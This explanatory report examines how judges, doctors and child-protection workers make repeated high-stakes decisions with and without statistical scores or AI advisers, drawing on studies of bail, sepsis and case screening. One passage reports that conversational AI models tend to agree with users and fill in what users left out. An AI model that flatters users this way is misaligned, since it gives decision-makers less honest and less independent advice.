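# Human Judgement and Algorithmic Advice in Repeated High-Stakes Decisions

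## Repeated high-stakes decisions and the kinds of help people use

A repeated high-stakes decision is a choice of the same kind that someone makes many times, each time with serious consequences for a person. Judges who set bail, doctors who choose treatments and caseworkers who pick which families to visit make such decisions, often several in a day. Forecasters do too, when others act on their forecasts. Emigrating usually does not count, because most people do it at most once and never build up a record. The term also excludes routine choices with minor consequences, such as reordering office stationery, even if they leave a long record.

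People who make these decisions have always asked one another for advice. Statistical formulas are also an old source of help. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) discusses a 1954 monograph in which the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies comparing clinicians' forecasts with those of simple formulas. Conversational AI models arrived much later. An adviser is any source of help, human or machine, that does not itself make the final decision. Decision support usually means a tool that gives a decision-maker predictions, recommendations or warnings about the case at hand.

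### A bail hearing, a sepsis patient, a call about a child

In the United States, a judge decides on what terms an arrested person may go home until trial. *Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2018) ranks this among the most common and consequential court decisions for defendants. Those who cannot post bail may wait for trial in jail or pay a bail bondsman a high fee. The judge weighs that burden against the risk that the defendant will miss court and, in many places, the risk of a new crime. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where judges mainly choose between a signature bond (release without a deposit) and cash bail (a deposit with the court). That choice does not fully determine who stays in jail, because some defendants pay the cash and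 leave, while others have a signature bond but are held at the request of immigration authorities.

Doctors in intensive care make the same decision repeatedly for the same patient. Sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, is a leading cause of death in hospitals. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, a study of how doctors use AI information about sepsis, describes the main treatments as intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) early on, and later perhaps diuretics to remove excess fluid, which can injure organs. Some strategies lead to fewer deaths than others, but a doctor cannot necessarily know which is better at the time. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 American critical-care physicians deliberately complex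 written cases. Without advice, the physicians chose a treatment that a panel of five sepsis experts rated as optimal 47.1% of the time. They also disagreed widely, collectively choosing an average of 7.7 different treatments per case from 14 to 16 options.

Child-protection agencies in the United States receive about four million calls a year alleging abuse or neglect, concerning roughly a tenth of the country's children. Agencies cannot visit every family. In the Colorado county that *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) studies, teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning to review new referrals and decide within minutes whether to send an investigator. They send one in about 30% of cases. Some of the other families get an optional visit or a light service, while the rest are not contacted and often never learn that anyone reported them. Mistakes at this stage seem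 to be common. Grimon and Mills calculate from California records that most children with a first confirmed finding of maltreatment had an earlier report that no one investigated.

The judge decides alone but hears from both lawyers. The doctor has the patient in the room and can change course a few hours later. The social workers decide as a group about a child none of them may ever meet. Advice that suits one of these settings could easily fail in another.

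### What repetition makes possible, and what it does not guarantee

One bad outcome is weak evidence about the quality of a decision. If a judge releases a defendant with a 10% chance of missing court and the defendant misses it, the judge may still have decided well. Across a thousand such defendants, though, someone can count how many came back and compare the figure with another judge's or the previous year's. Repetition also makes experiments possible, because an organisation can randomly choose which cases get an adviser. Grimon and Mills did this with the households of 4,681 children, and Ben-Michael and colleagues used data from bail hearings in which chance determined whether the judge saw a risk assessment.

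Repeating a decision also forms habits and, under good conditions, builds skill. Kahneman and Klein describe commanders of firefighting companies who usually thought of a single plan, ran it through in their heads to see whether it would work, and acted on it. Over more than a decade of fires, they had learned patterns that newer colleagues did not know. Kahneman and Klein also describe nurses in a neonatal intensive-care unit who could pick out infants with life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, though at first they could not explain how. By contrast, when Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training as a young psychologist in the Israeli army, he felt sure that he had understood each one, even after statistics from the training school showed that the assessments predicted next to nothing. He called this unjustified confidence the illusion of validity.

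Experience produced skill in one setting and only confidence in the other. The two authors, who came from rival schools of research, agreed on the reason: skill needs a setting regular enough to be predictable and a chance to learn its regularities. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, put the second condition more strictly, and ask for feedback that is both immediate and accurate. (Skill can also fade, for instance when a tool takes over the part of the work that kept it in practice.)

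People making decisions about bail, sepsis and child protection all get poor feedback, for different reasons. In bail, outcomes are visible only for some decisions, a problem statisticians call selective labels. A judge can find out whether a defendant released on a signature bond came back to court, but nobody can observe whether a defendant given cash bail would have come back without it. A judge who is far too strict therefore sees very little evidence of the mistake. Child-protection teams have a similar problem with the families they leave alone. If a child in one of those families is harmed, the harm may show up months later in hospital records that the team never sees, or not be recorded at all.

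Intensive care doctors nearly always see what happens to their patients, but the outcome is hard to interpret. Azamfirei (2026), in *Decisions, outcomes, and learning from what didn't go wrong*, points out that survival also depends on the patient's physiology, on a colleague who steps in at the right moment, and on luck. Bad outcomes prompt a review, but a poor choice that happens to end well does not, so it can become routine. Predictions can also be self-fulfilling. *Cognitive biases in clinical decision-making in prehospital critical care*, a review of research on emergency medicine, includes work on the period after cardiac arrest, when doctors act on their own forecasts and rarely get unbiased feedback on them. A doctor who expects no recovery may withdraw treatment, and the patient's death then seems to confirm the prediction.

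### Three kinds of adviser

The oldest kind of help is a colleague, who can look at the patient and ask about something the decision-maker forgot to mention. In the Colorado teams, colleagues advise one another until they reach a unanimous decision. But colleagues are busy, often share the same training and therefore the same blind spots, and are inconsistent. Kahneman and Klein note that people who judge identical case information on two occasions often reach different conclusions.

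A fixed score or trained model turns a set list of facts into a number. The Public Safety Assessment, which American courts use at bail hearings, is among the simplest of these tools. According to *About the Public Safety Assessment*, a guide from APPR, which supports courts in using the tool, it draws on nine factors covering age, criminal history, the current offence and past court appearances. A published points system converts these into estimates of three risks: missing court, a new arrest, and a new arrest for violence. Its developers derived the points from about 750,000 past cases, and anyone with the facts can check a score by hand. The assessment produces only scores, and each jurisdiction writes its own rules for turning them into suggested conditions of release.

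The tool in Colorado is less transparent. Its designers fitted a statistical model to about 500,000 past referrals, using several hundred variables. Most of these are useful because they record a family's earlier contact with child protection. The model estimates the chance that the agency will place a child in foster care within two years, and social workers see this as a score from 1 to 20. A score of 1 means a chance below 0.5%, a score of 15 means 14%, and a score of 20 means 48%. The workers know what goes into the model but get no explanation of why a particular child scores high or low. The sepsis system that Sivaraman and colleagues tested is more complex. It uses a deep-learning model to find similar past patients, estimates the risk of death under twelve combinations of fluids and vasopressors, and ranks the combinations.

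Conversational AI models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, have no fixed list of inputs. A doctor can type in an unusual detail that no score has a field for, ask for a forecast, and then ask for the best objection to it. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) puts the monthly users of such systems at more than a billion. It also lists weaknesses that matter in an adviser: the models rarely ask clarifying questions, tend to fill in whatever the user left out, and lean towards agreeing with the user.

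Employees may already be using a conversational model when their organisation believes it has not adopted one. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) considers an employee who receives a recommendation from the employer's system and then asks a personal AI assistant for a second opinion. In the study's online forecasting game, 69 participants made a first estimate, saw advice and then gave a final figure. Influence in such games is usually measured by the weight on advice, which is how far a person moves from a first estimate towards the advice, as a share of the distance between them. Someone who first expects 100 claims, hears 200 from an adviser and settles on 130 has put a weight of 30% on the advice. When participants saw recommendations from two AI sources, they kept roughly a third of the weight on their own first estimate.

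### Supplying an answer, or acting as a thinking partner

All of these advisers can supply an answer. Some can also act as a thinking partner, which means they engage with the decision-maker's own reasoning through questions, criticism or an independent second opinion. The phrase is common in education. *Critical Thinking with Generative AI* (2026) describes a statistics course in which students had to use a language model to test their own arguments, not to produce them. *AI as a Sparring Partner* (2026) presents much the same idea and adds that the user can also challenge what the model proposes.

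Suppose a patient with sepsis and a weak heart has had two litres of fluid, but their blood pressure is still low and their breathing is getting harder. An adviser that supplies an answer might recommend stopping fluids and starting a vasopressor. The doctor accepts, adjusts or ignores the recommendation, and may never have formed their own plan.

With a thinking partner, the doctor would first write down a plan, say another litre of fluid. The adviser might then ask why the doctor thinks the patient is still responding to fluid, point out that the first two litres did little and that the heart may not cope with a third, and ask what reading over the next hour would change the plan. Or it might work out its own plan without seeing the doctor's, so that the two can be compared. The doctor may start the vasopressor with either kind of help, but with a thinking partner the reasons are the doctor's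 own, and the doctor has had to say in advance what would count as being wrong. This also takes longer, which is a drawback on a busy ward.

The same conversational model can either make a choice for users or help them reason through it, depending on what they ask for. Cheng and colleagues sorted requests about personal matters into these two kinds, which they described to participants as "Tell me what to think or do" and "Help me work it out myself". Asking the model to pick one course of action is the first kind, and asking it to lay out the options is the second. In two public collections of conversations, users asked the model to choose for them in 44% and 45% of the requests about choosing an action. Those were private questions about things like fitness goals and how to spend an evening, so the share among doctors or judges could well be different.

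These kinds of help overlap. A recommendation alone can prompt someone to think, and one physician in the sepsis experiment reported spending more time on the patient because the AI felt like someone watching and judging the decision.

### Overrides, contextual knowledge and two standards of success

An override is a final decision that departs from the adviser's recommendation. In the Dane County trial, the judge had the recommendation in 948 hearings and departed from it in about a quarter of them. Most of these overrides were lenient. In 17.1% of the 948 hearings, the judge chose a signature bond when the recommendation was cash bail, and in 7.4% the judge chose cash bail when the recommendation was a signature bond. These figures don't show whether the overrides were wise. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang ask whether overrides in bail decisions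 add valuable private information or bring back human biases and mistakes.

Contextual knowledge is relevant information that the person has and the model does not. Economists call it private information. A judge hears about the strength of the evidence and the defendant's family, job and health, and sometimes hears from the victim. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, gives homelessness and an out-of-state address as examples of facts that researchers found in case reports.

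The Colorado child protection score leaves out the allegation that prompted the call. State law requires an investigation where there is a clear allegation of sexual abuse, even if the family has no history that could raise the score. A family with a long history probably scores high even when the new complaint describes nothing that the law counts as abuse or neglect. It helps if workers know about such gaps, but according to *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (2022), decision-makers often do not clearly understand which information the algorithm has. A judge who does not know that a score already includes a defendant's criminal record could easily count the record twice.

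People can also misjudge the adviser. Automation bias is following a machine's advice even when other available evidence shows that the advice is wrong. Algorithm aversion is rejecting an algorithm's advice, often after seeing the algorithm make a mistake, even though it is more accurate than the alternative.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, distinguish between augmentation, where a person with an adviser does better than the person alone, and synergy, where the two together do better than either alone. One experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews showed augmentation without synergy: people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 69%. This pattern seems to be common. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 420 more recent papers and found that combinations on average did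 better than people alone but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone.

Anyone thinking of bringing an adviser into a courtroom, a ward or a child-protection office therefore has to ask under what conditions it would improve decisions, and compared with what. The law sometimes settles part of the comparison. For legal and practical reasons, Grimon and Mills could not run a group of cases in which the algorithm decided alone, so their trial compared teams that had the score with teams that did not. Where a person must decide, augmentation is a reasonable aim. Where the adviser could lawfully and safely decide alone, the person's involvement needs to be justified, and synergy is the fairer test. A new adviser may also replace an old one. If a doctor stops phoning a colleague at night because the model answers faster, the model has to do better than the colleague did.

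## Measuring how well people decide without help

An organisation cannot tell whether an adviser improved its decisions unless it has a record of how good they were before. This means measuring how often people are right, whether they agree with one another, whether they decide the same way when they see the same case again, how they compare with a simple formula, and whether they get feedback they could learn from. Old case files contain much of this information but rarely include probability estimates. A judge may release a defendant after estimating the risk of a missed court date at 5% or at 30%, and the file would be the same. It helps to ask decision-makers to write down their estimates for a few months before the adviser is introduced.

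### Accuracy against outcomes

The share of correct predictions is often a bad measure of accuracy. If fewer than 5% of arrested people went on to reoffend, as in an example from *Man and machine*, someone who always predicted "no new crime" would be right more than 95% of the time but would never identify anyone who reoffended.

Two other measures cope better with rare outcomes. Calibration compares stated probabilities with what happened. A judge is well calibrated at 10% if about one in ten of the defendants given that risk miss court. The area under the curve, or AUC, measures ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen defendant who missed court had received a higher risk estimate than a randomly chosen defendant who came back, with ties counted as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. A judge needs both good calibration and good ranking, because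 one who gave every defendant a 15% risk in a city where 15% miss court would be well calibrated but have an AUC of 0.5.

The AUC one can reasonably expect depends on how predictable the outcome is. *Man and machine* summarises a systematic review of six pretrial risk tools, which found AUCs between 0.64 and 0.73. A bail judge with an AUC of 0.68 would be doing about as well as the tools, and 0.9 would be an unrealistic standard.

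The measured outcome also has to match the purpose of the decision. Bail comes close, because the judge's legal task is little more than a forecast. Sentencing has other purposes, so a judge may give a long sentence for a grave crime to someone unlikely to reoffend, and it would be a mistake to score that sentence as a failed prediction. Economists call this error omitted payoff bias.

### Consistency between people and within one person

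Outcomes can take years to arrive, while a consistency check, often called a noise audit, may take an afternoon. Several people judge the same files without conferring, and someone counts how often they agree. Raw agreement flatters them, because two people tossing coins would also agree half the time. The usual correction is a statistic called kappa, which expresses the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most there could have been:

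kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two officers read the same 100 applications for release. One grants 50, the other grants 51, and they reach the same answer on 75. If their answers were unrelated, they would agree on about 50 applications, so chance agreement is 50%. Kappa is (0.75 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.5, which puts the officers halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

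Now suppose that both officers grant 90 of the 100 and agree on 82. The agreement rate is higher, but chance alone would produce 82 agreements (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82), so kappa is zero. When an office grants nearly every case, its officers can agree on most of them even if their few refusals are close to random.

In the first example, the result for 25 applicants depended on which officer got the file. If each file has a right answer, one of the two officers was wrong every time they disagreed, so together they made at least 25 errors. Agreement does not guarantee accuracy, since two officers who share a mistaken belief could agree on all 100 files. To check whether one person decides consistently, an organisation can give them some of the same files again a few weeks later, with the names changed and new cases mixed in.

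Officers can disagree for two reasons. They may rank the applicants identically but differ in how much risk they will accept, which a manager can fix by setting a common threshold. Or they may rank the applicants differently, in which case a common threshold won't help much. Asking each officer for a probability as well as a decision makes it possible to tell the two apart.

Two judges almost never decide the same case in real courts, but researchers can compare judges when chance determines who hears each case. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in the working paper *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, studied arrests in New York City between 2008 and 2013, where the judge a defendant faced depended largely on who was working that day. They sorted the judges into fifths by leniency. The most lenient fifth released 82.9% of defendants and the strictest 60.6%, although the defendants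 were similar on average. According to *Man and machine*, studies of asylum cases assigned by chance found extreme differences between judges. Some also found hints that judges lean against their own last decision, becoming more likely to refuse a case after a run of approvals.

### A simple formula as the yardstick

A person's accuracy is hard to interpret without a comparison, and the easiest one to use is a formula. Meehl's 1954 monograph started the long argument about which does better. It covered about twenty studies that forecast outcomes such as academic success, patients' relapse into old behaviour and violence. Most of the human forecasters were clinical psychologists. Kahneman and Klein report that the formulas were more accurate in almost every case, although they used only part of the information the clinicians had. Meehl attributed this partly to clinicians' tendency to ignore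 base rates, meaning how common an outcome is in general, when they discussed an individual.

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), the largest tally, pooled studies of human health and behaviour and found that formulas were on average about 10% more accurate than clinicians. By Kahneman and Klein's count, the formula did better in 63 of the 136 studies, the clinicians did better in 8, and 65 showed no real difference. The formulas' clearest advantages included predicting college grades, throat infections, job turnover and suicide attempts. A formula that only matches a clinician's accuracy is still useful because it takes seconds and gives the same answer every time.

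These were mostly formulas with carefully fitted weights. Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), asked how crude a formula could be and still predict better than people. In 1969 the psychology faculty at the University of Oregon rated 111 graduate students on a five-point scale, from "outstanding" down to "dropped out in academic difficulty". The admissions committee's ratings at entry had a correlation of only 0.19 with the faculty's, though that figure covers just 23 students because the committee's scale had changed slightly from year to year. A regression on exam scores, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the student's college reached 0.38 when tested on students whose data had not been used to set its weights. Dawes then put the three measures on a common scale and added them up. The sum had a correlation of 0.48 with the faculty's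 ratings.

The same pattern appeared in other data that Dawes assembled. The table gives average correlations with the true outcome. "Random weights" means the average for 10,000 formulas with randomly drawn weights, with only the direction of each cue fixed in advance (for example, better grades count in a student's favour).

| What people predicted | People | Formula imitating each person | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, tested on new cases |
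|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis in psychiatric patients | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades, predicted by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, predicted by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Fitted weights did best only in the first row, where there were data on 861 patients to fit. With few cases, a regression fits chance patterns in the sample. Dawes's rule of thumb is that fitted weights need 15 or 20 cases per cue to beat equal weights.

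The second column of figures is the strangest. In the study behind the first row, Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to diagnose patients from their scores on the 11 scales of a personality test. He then built a formula for each clinician from the weight the clinician seemed to give each scale. For 26 of the 29 clinicians, the formula made better diagnoses than the clinician did. Each formula applied the clinician's own policy the same way every time and added no knowledge the clinician lacked. Kahneman and Klein see no plausible explanation for the formulas' success except that the clinicians' judgements were noisy.

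A crude formula can beat human judgement largely because it is consistent, but also because exact weights matter little. If X and Y are unrelated cues, a formula that counts Y double (X + 2Y) and one that counts X double (2X + Y) give results that still correlate 0.80. Using roughly sensible weights consistently therefore loses little accuracy, while letting them drift from case to case adds error each time. In that first row, the clinicians' own weights did no better than random ones (0.31 against 0.30), but the clinicians did know which facts to look at and whether each one should raise or lower the prediction.

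Dawes describes a study in which expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, scored a set of features in each, and rated overall severity. The overall ratings did not predict how long patients lived, but the feature scores did once a regression combined them. The doctors had the expertise to identify and score the features that mattered, which a formula can't supply, but they could not combine those features into a useful prediction.

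When 43 loan officers picked which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years, they classified 74% of the firms correctly on average. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 80% correctly, and only nine of the officers beat it. A newer method in *Psychological AI* for predicting who will miss court is similarly simple. It selects a few predictors, estimates their weights, and then rounds the weights, giving up precision in order to predict better.

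Critics usually object that the studies used the wrong experts. Dawes answered that only 5 of Goldberg's 29 clinicians beat equal weights, that none beat the fitted formula, and that the critics had had 25 years to produce a better group. A dean objected that the formula's correlation of 0.4, against the committee's 0.2, was worthless because "twice nothing is nothing". Dawes pointed out that the formula explained 16% of the variation and the committee 4%, and doubted that anyone could predict most of the rest.

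Both replies are fair, but the evidence has limits. Kahneman and Klein note that these studies mostly involved noisy situations with weak cues, and that none found clinicians missing a strong clue that the formula used. People generally find strong clues if they have enough practice and quick feedback. A formula also needs a measurable outcome, many similar past cases and fairly stable conditions. Even then, a particular formula can be worse than the people it is meant to help. *Man and machine* reports that in Dane County, the Public Safety Assessment's recommendations alone misclassified more defendants than the judges' unaided decisions did, mostly because they called for cash bail too often.

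To set a baseline, an organisation can ask experienced staff which few facts they consider most informative, put those facts on a common scale, add them up, and compare the result with the staff's own record on the same cases. If the sum does better, some form of statistical help is worth trying, and it may not need to be expensive. If the staff do better, they may have contextual knowledge that the sum leaves out. The next section explains how to test for this.

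### When experience can be trusted

Many organisations have no formula or outcome data, so they have to judge from the nature of the work whether to trust their people's intuition. Both of Kahneman and Klein's conditions must hold, which means the setting is regular and people have a real chance to learn its patterns from quick, clear feedback. Confidence is no substitute for either condition, because it depends more on whether the information forms a coherent story than on how good the information is.

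A weather forecaster meets both conditions for most of the job. Tomorrow's temperature is closely related to today's pressure, wind and cloud, and by the next evening the forecaster knows whether the forecast was right. Forecasts don't affect the weather, and every one can be checked against what happened. Forecasters are still better at predicting routine temperature and rain than hail, which probably gives them far less practice. Kahneman and Klein call such uneven skill fractionated expertise and think it is the rule in most professions. Political forecasters looking years ahead have much worse conditions for learning. In Philip Tetlock's study of such forecasts, highly educated experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers.

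A parole board deciding which prisoners may leave early has only weak regularities to learn from. *Man and machine* summarises a meta-analysis of 68 studies that found an average AUC of 0.66 for tools that predict criminal offending, so even a consistent method has limited accuracy. Feedback is worse still, because news of a new offence takes months or years to arrive, depends on someone reporting the crime, and never comes for prisoners the board kept inside. Board members may well become good at parts of the work, such as spotting a release plan that will fail in the first week. But under Kahneman and Klein's conditions, twenty years on the board is weak evidence that a member can tell who will reoffend.

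Some feedback is misleading. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients on the ward were about to develop typhoid. The physician checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, without washing hands between patients, and so spread the disease and confirmed the hunches.

An organisation can also change the feedback people get. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* describes an experiment in which Julia Dressel and Hany Farid showed each of 400 online participants 50 short descriptions of real defendants and asked whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years. The participants were right 62% of the time, against 65% for COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts use. They were amateurs, but unlike judges they learned straight away whether each answer was right. People did considerably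 worse in later studies without immediate feedback, and *Man and machine* attributes the good result largely to that feedback.

An organisation can test whether feedback improves accuracy by telling a randomly chosen half of its staff how their decisions turned out, then comparing them with the other half after some months. If feedback helps, it may be a cheaper remedy than an algorithmic adviser. The organisation should do this before introducing a tool, because people can lose skill once they rely on one.

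### Selective labels: the outcomes nobody sees

The gap that keeps a parole board from learning also makes it hard to measure how well the board decides. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, attributes this problem to the data used to judge a new system, which come from the decisions the system is supposed to improve. Bail decisions are one example of this problem.

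Suppose a judge sees 100 young defendants with the same charge and the same record. The judge notices that 20 of them have gang tattoos, thinks these 20 are more likely to disappear, and jails them. The other 80 go home, and 8 miss court. A researcher working from court records, which don't mention tattoos, sees a 10% failure rate among those released. To estimate what would have happened if a formula had released all 100, the researcher assumes the same rate for the 20 in jail and predicts 10 missed court dates. But if the judge was right about the tattoos, and 12 of those 20 would have missed court, the true total is 20, twice the estimate, so the formula looks better than it is. The records would be the same if the tattoos meant nothing and the judge had jailed 20 people for no benefit.

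However, this problem arises only when a formula recommends releasing someone the judge jailed, because evaluators must then guess whether that person would have missed court. When the formula recommends jailing someone the judge released, the records show whether that person missed court, and a person in jail cannot miss it.

Kleinberg and colleagues built their study around this asymmetry. They chose New York because state law required judges to consider only whether a defendant would return to court, so few other goals could confound the comparison. "Crime" in their main New York results means failing to appear. They trained a machine-learning model on the defendants whom judges had released, using age, current charge and past record, and tested it on cases they had held back. Among the 1% of defendants whom the model ranked as riskiest, judges released 48.5%, and 56.3% of those released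 missed court.

This alone doesn't prove that the judges were mistaken. They might have seen the risk clearly but thought jail too harsh except in extreme cases. Kleinberg and colleagues separated the two explanations by using differences in leniency between judges. Judges in the same courthouse on similar days saw similar defendants, so the extra people a stricter judge jailed should have been the riskiest of those a lenient judge would have released. The second most lenient fifth of judges jailed 6.6 percentage points more defendants than the most lenient fifth. All of these extra people could have come from the riskiest 12% of defendants, but only a third did. The extra jailing cut missed court dates by 9.9%. Choosing the same number of people by predicted risk would have cut them by 20.1%. That figure is based on recorded outcomes, because lenient judges had released these defendants.

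Evaluating a complete re-ranking does require guesses, because it would release some people whom judges had jailed. The researchers assigned these people the outcomes of released defendants with similar records. In the version published in 2018, Kleinberg and colleagues estimate on that basis that releasing defendants in order of predicted risk could cut crime by up to 24.7% with no change in the jailing rate, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. Either gain could be achieved while also reducing racial disparities.

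The working paper tests how much its results depend on guesses about jailed defendants by assuming the worst case, that everyone jailed by the most lenient fifth of judges would have missed court if released. The estimated reduction in missed court dates then shrinks to 58.3% of the main estimate and the reduction in jailing to 44.2%, leaving very roughly a 14% cut in missed court dates or an 18% cut in jailing. These effects are still large given such a harsh assumption. However, the estimates also assume that judges would follow every recommendation, which real judges do not. The New York judges already received a release recommendation from a six-item checklist, so the gains are relative to judges who had modest help.

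The researchers also repeated Goldberg's exercise on a much larger scale. They trained a second model to predict the judges' decisions, then used its predictions to set the order in which defendants would be released, starting with those judges were most likely to release. This model did much better than the judges. When judges departed from their usual patterns, perhaps because of mood or a defendant's appearance, they did more harm than good on average. A clearer recurring error was that judges gave too much weight to the current charge. They tended to release high-risk people who faced a minor charge and to treat low-risk people with a serious charge as dangerous.

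*Man and machine* reports Ashesh Rambachan's reanalysis of the same New York data, which made weaker assumptions about what judges want. At least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Letting a model make the decisions where these mistakes occurred gave better results than leaving them to the judges. Replacing every decision gave mixed results, depending on how one weighs jail against missed court dates. A court that measures only its overall accuracy would miss these mistakes, so it is worth keeping records by judge and by type of case where there are enough cases.

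## Testing whether people know something the model does not

Suppose a formula that has been right about a professor for years gives a 90% chance that the professor will go to the cinema on Friday night. On Friday morning the professor breaks a leg. Anyone who knows this should ignore the formula. A statistician could hardly have included broken legs in it, because so few people in the data would have had one. Meehl, who usually favoured formulas, used this example to concede that a person can sometimes know better. Psychologists still use "broken leg" to mean a rare fact that makes a normally reliable prediction wrong.

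CogSci Summaries, a collection of notes on research papers, quotes a 1989 article in which Dawes, David Faust and Meehl accept that a clinician can beat a formula by spotting a rare fact. But they add that clinicians left to themselves "apparently identify too many 'exceptions'" and are less accurate than if they had always followed the formula.

The psychologist Gordon Allport had made a stronger case for individual judgement in 1942. He argued that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it does not follow that a particular one has an 80% chance of reoffending, because that person either will or won't, and someone who knew all the causes could say which. Meehl agreed that every case is unique. But nobody at a parole hearing knows all the causes, and someone who predicts that every member of the group will reoffend will be right 80% of the time, so a person who judges each delinquent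 individually has to be right more often than that.

Suppose a formula is right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and a caseworker overrides it in 20. Each override either corrects an error or creates one. If the caseworker picks the 20 cases at random, about 4 overrides correct an error and 16 create one, so accuracy falls from 80% to 68%. To break even, the caseworker has to pick cases where the formula is wrong half the time, which is two and a half times its overall error rate. A broken leg is easily a good enough reason to override, but "seemed evasive on the phone" probably isn't.

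The break-even point moves if one kind of error is much worse than the other. If sending a septic patient home is ten times as bad as an unnecessary admission, a doctor who overrides "discharge" is right to do so even when nine in ten of those patients turn out fine. However, a well-designed formula would already use a lower threshold for admission.

A broken leg is also unusually good evidence. Anyone can check it, it almost settles the question, and nobody needs a theory of the professor's personality to see why. Much of what a judge notices about a defendant is weaker on all three counts.

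### Comparing each judge with the score at the same release rate

Counting how many overrides turned out well is a poor test of whether people know something the model does not, because nobody sees what a jailed defendant would have done if released (the selective labels problem). A judge may also override a score because they accept more or less risk than its designers did. That is a difference in values and isn't evidence about who predicts better.

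Angelova and colleagues separated skill from strictness by letting the score release exactly as many people as the judge did:

effect of discretion = judge's misconduct rate − score's misconduct rate at the same release rate

Misconduct here means missing court or facing a new arrest, and the rate covers only the people released. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 13 of those 80 commit misconduct. If releasing the 80 with the lowest scores would have led to only 10 cases, the judge's choices led to three more cases than that. A judge who ranked defendants exactly as the score did would get a result of zero, however strict or lenient they were.

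The researchers applied the test in a large mid-Atlantic city whose pretrial agency had supplied risk scores since the mid-2000s. Their data cover 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020. For each case, the judge received a report with two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest, along with the facts behind them and a recommendation. A 6 for new arrest always led to a recommendation to detain. Judges overrode 54% of the recommendations to detain and 12% of the recommendations to release. They usually decided from the report before the hearing, which rarely lasted five minutes, so the researchers could see most of what the judges had seen.

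The researchers still needed to know how the defendants whom judges had jailed would have behaved if released. For each cut-off on the score, they took all the defendants at or below it and calculated the share each judge had released, which varied, and the misconduct rate among those released. As in New York, shifts largely decided which judge a defendant faced, so they could plot one point per judge, fit a line, and read off the misconduct rate where the release rate reached 100%. Many judges released nearly everyone with a low score, so the researchers did not have to extend the line far. For all defendants together, they estimated a misconduct rate of 14.7% if everyone were released. Repeating this at successive cut-offs showed how the score would have done at any release rate from just under 70% upwards.

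Judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, an increase of about 15%. An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the score, and the other 10% beat it. Nearly 70% of all the judges did no better than a lottery that released the same number of people at random, although that estimate has a margin of error of almost 30 points either way.

The averages suggest that the judges were jailing the wrong people. Of the defendants they released, 15.9% got into trouble, which is more than the 14.7% expected if they had released everyone. Since the judges jailed 17% of defendants, this implies that only about 9% of those jailed would have got into trouble if released, though this figure is very uncertain. Releasing everyone would have raised the number of defendants who got into trouble from about 13 to about 15 in every 100, but it would also have kept 17 more people out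 of jail.

If the researchers had ignored the random assignment of judges and considered only the best and worst possible behaviour of jailed defendants, the share of judges who did worse than the score could have been anything from 0% to 98%. When they extended the fitted line only as far as the most lenient judge at each cut-off, and made best- and worst-case guesses about the remaining defendants, the share was still at least 87%.

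The judges may also have had aims other than low misconduct. The law in this city allows them to consider only misconduct at this stage, but some may care more about violent crime than about missed court dates. Counting only missed court dates, only new arrests or only violent arrests gave similar results. With each offence weighted by its cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the city's score. That score was also a modest benchmark, since a machine-learning model trained on the same facts beat an estimated 95% of the judges.

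Luck does not explain the differences between judges either. The researchers split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. After they allowed for statistical noise, the correlation between performance in the two halves was 0.64.

### What the better judges noticed

Judges' experience, sex, race, party, law degree and past work as a prosecutor did not predict whether they beat the score. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the stronger group, and no other background characteristic clearly mattered. The stronger judges overrode the score about as often as the weaker ones did, and for defendants who looked much the same on the facts the score used.

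The difference between the groups lay in how they used the other information. Following Goldberg, Angelova and colleagues built a formula to predict each group's releases from the facts the score used, then compared the judges with their formulas. The weaker judges did worse than their formula, as most of Goldberg's clinicians had, but the stronger judges did better than theirs, so whatever led them to depart from their usual pattern was useful information. This is probably the best evidence in the study that some people have real contextual knowledge.

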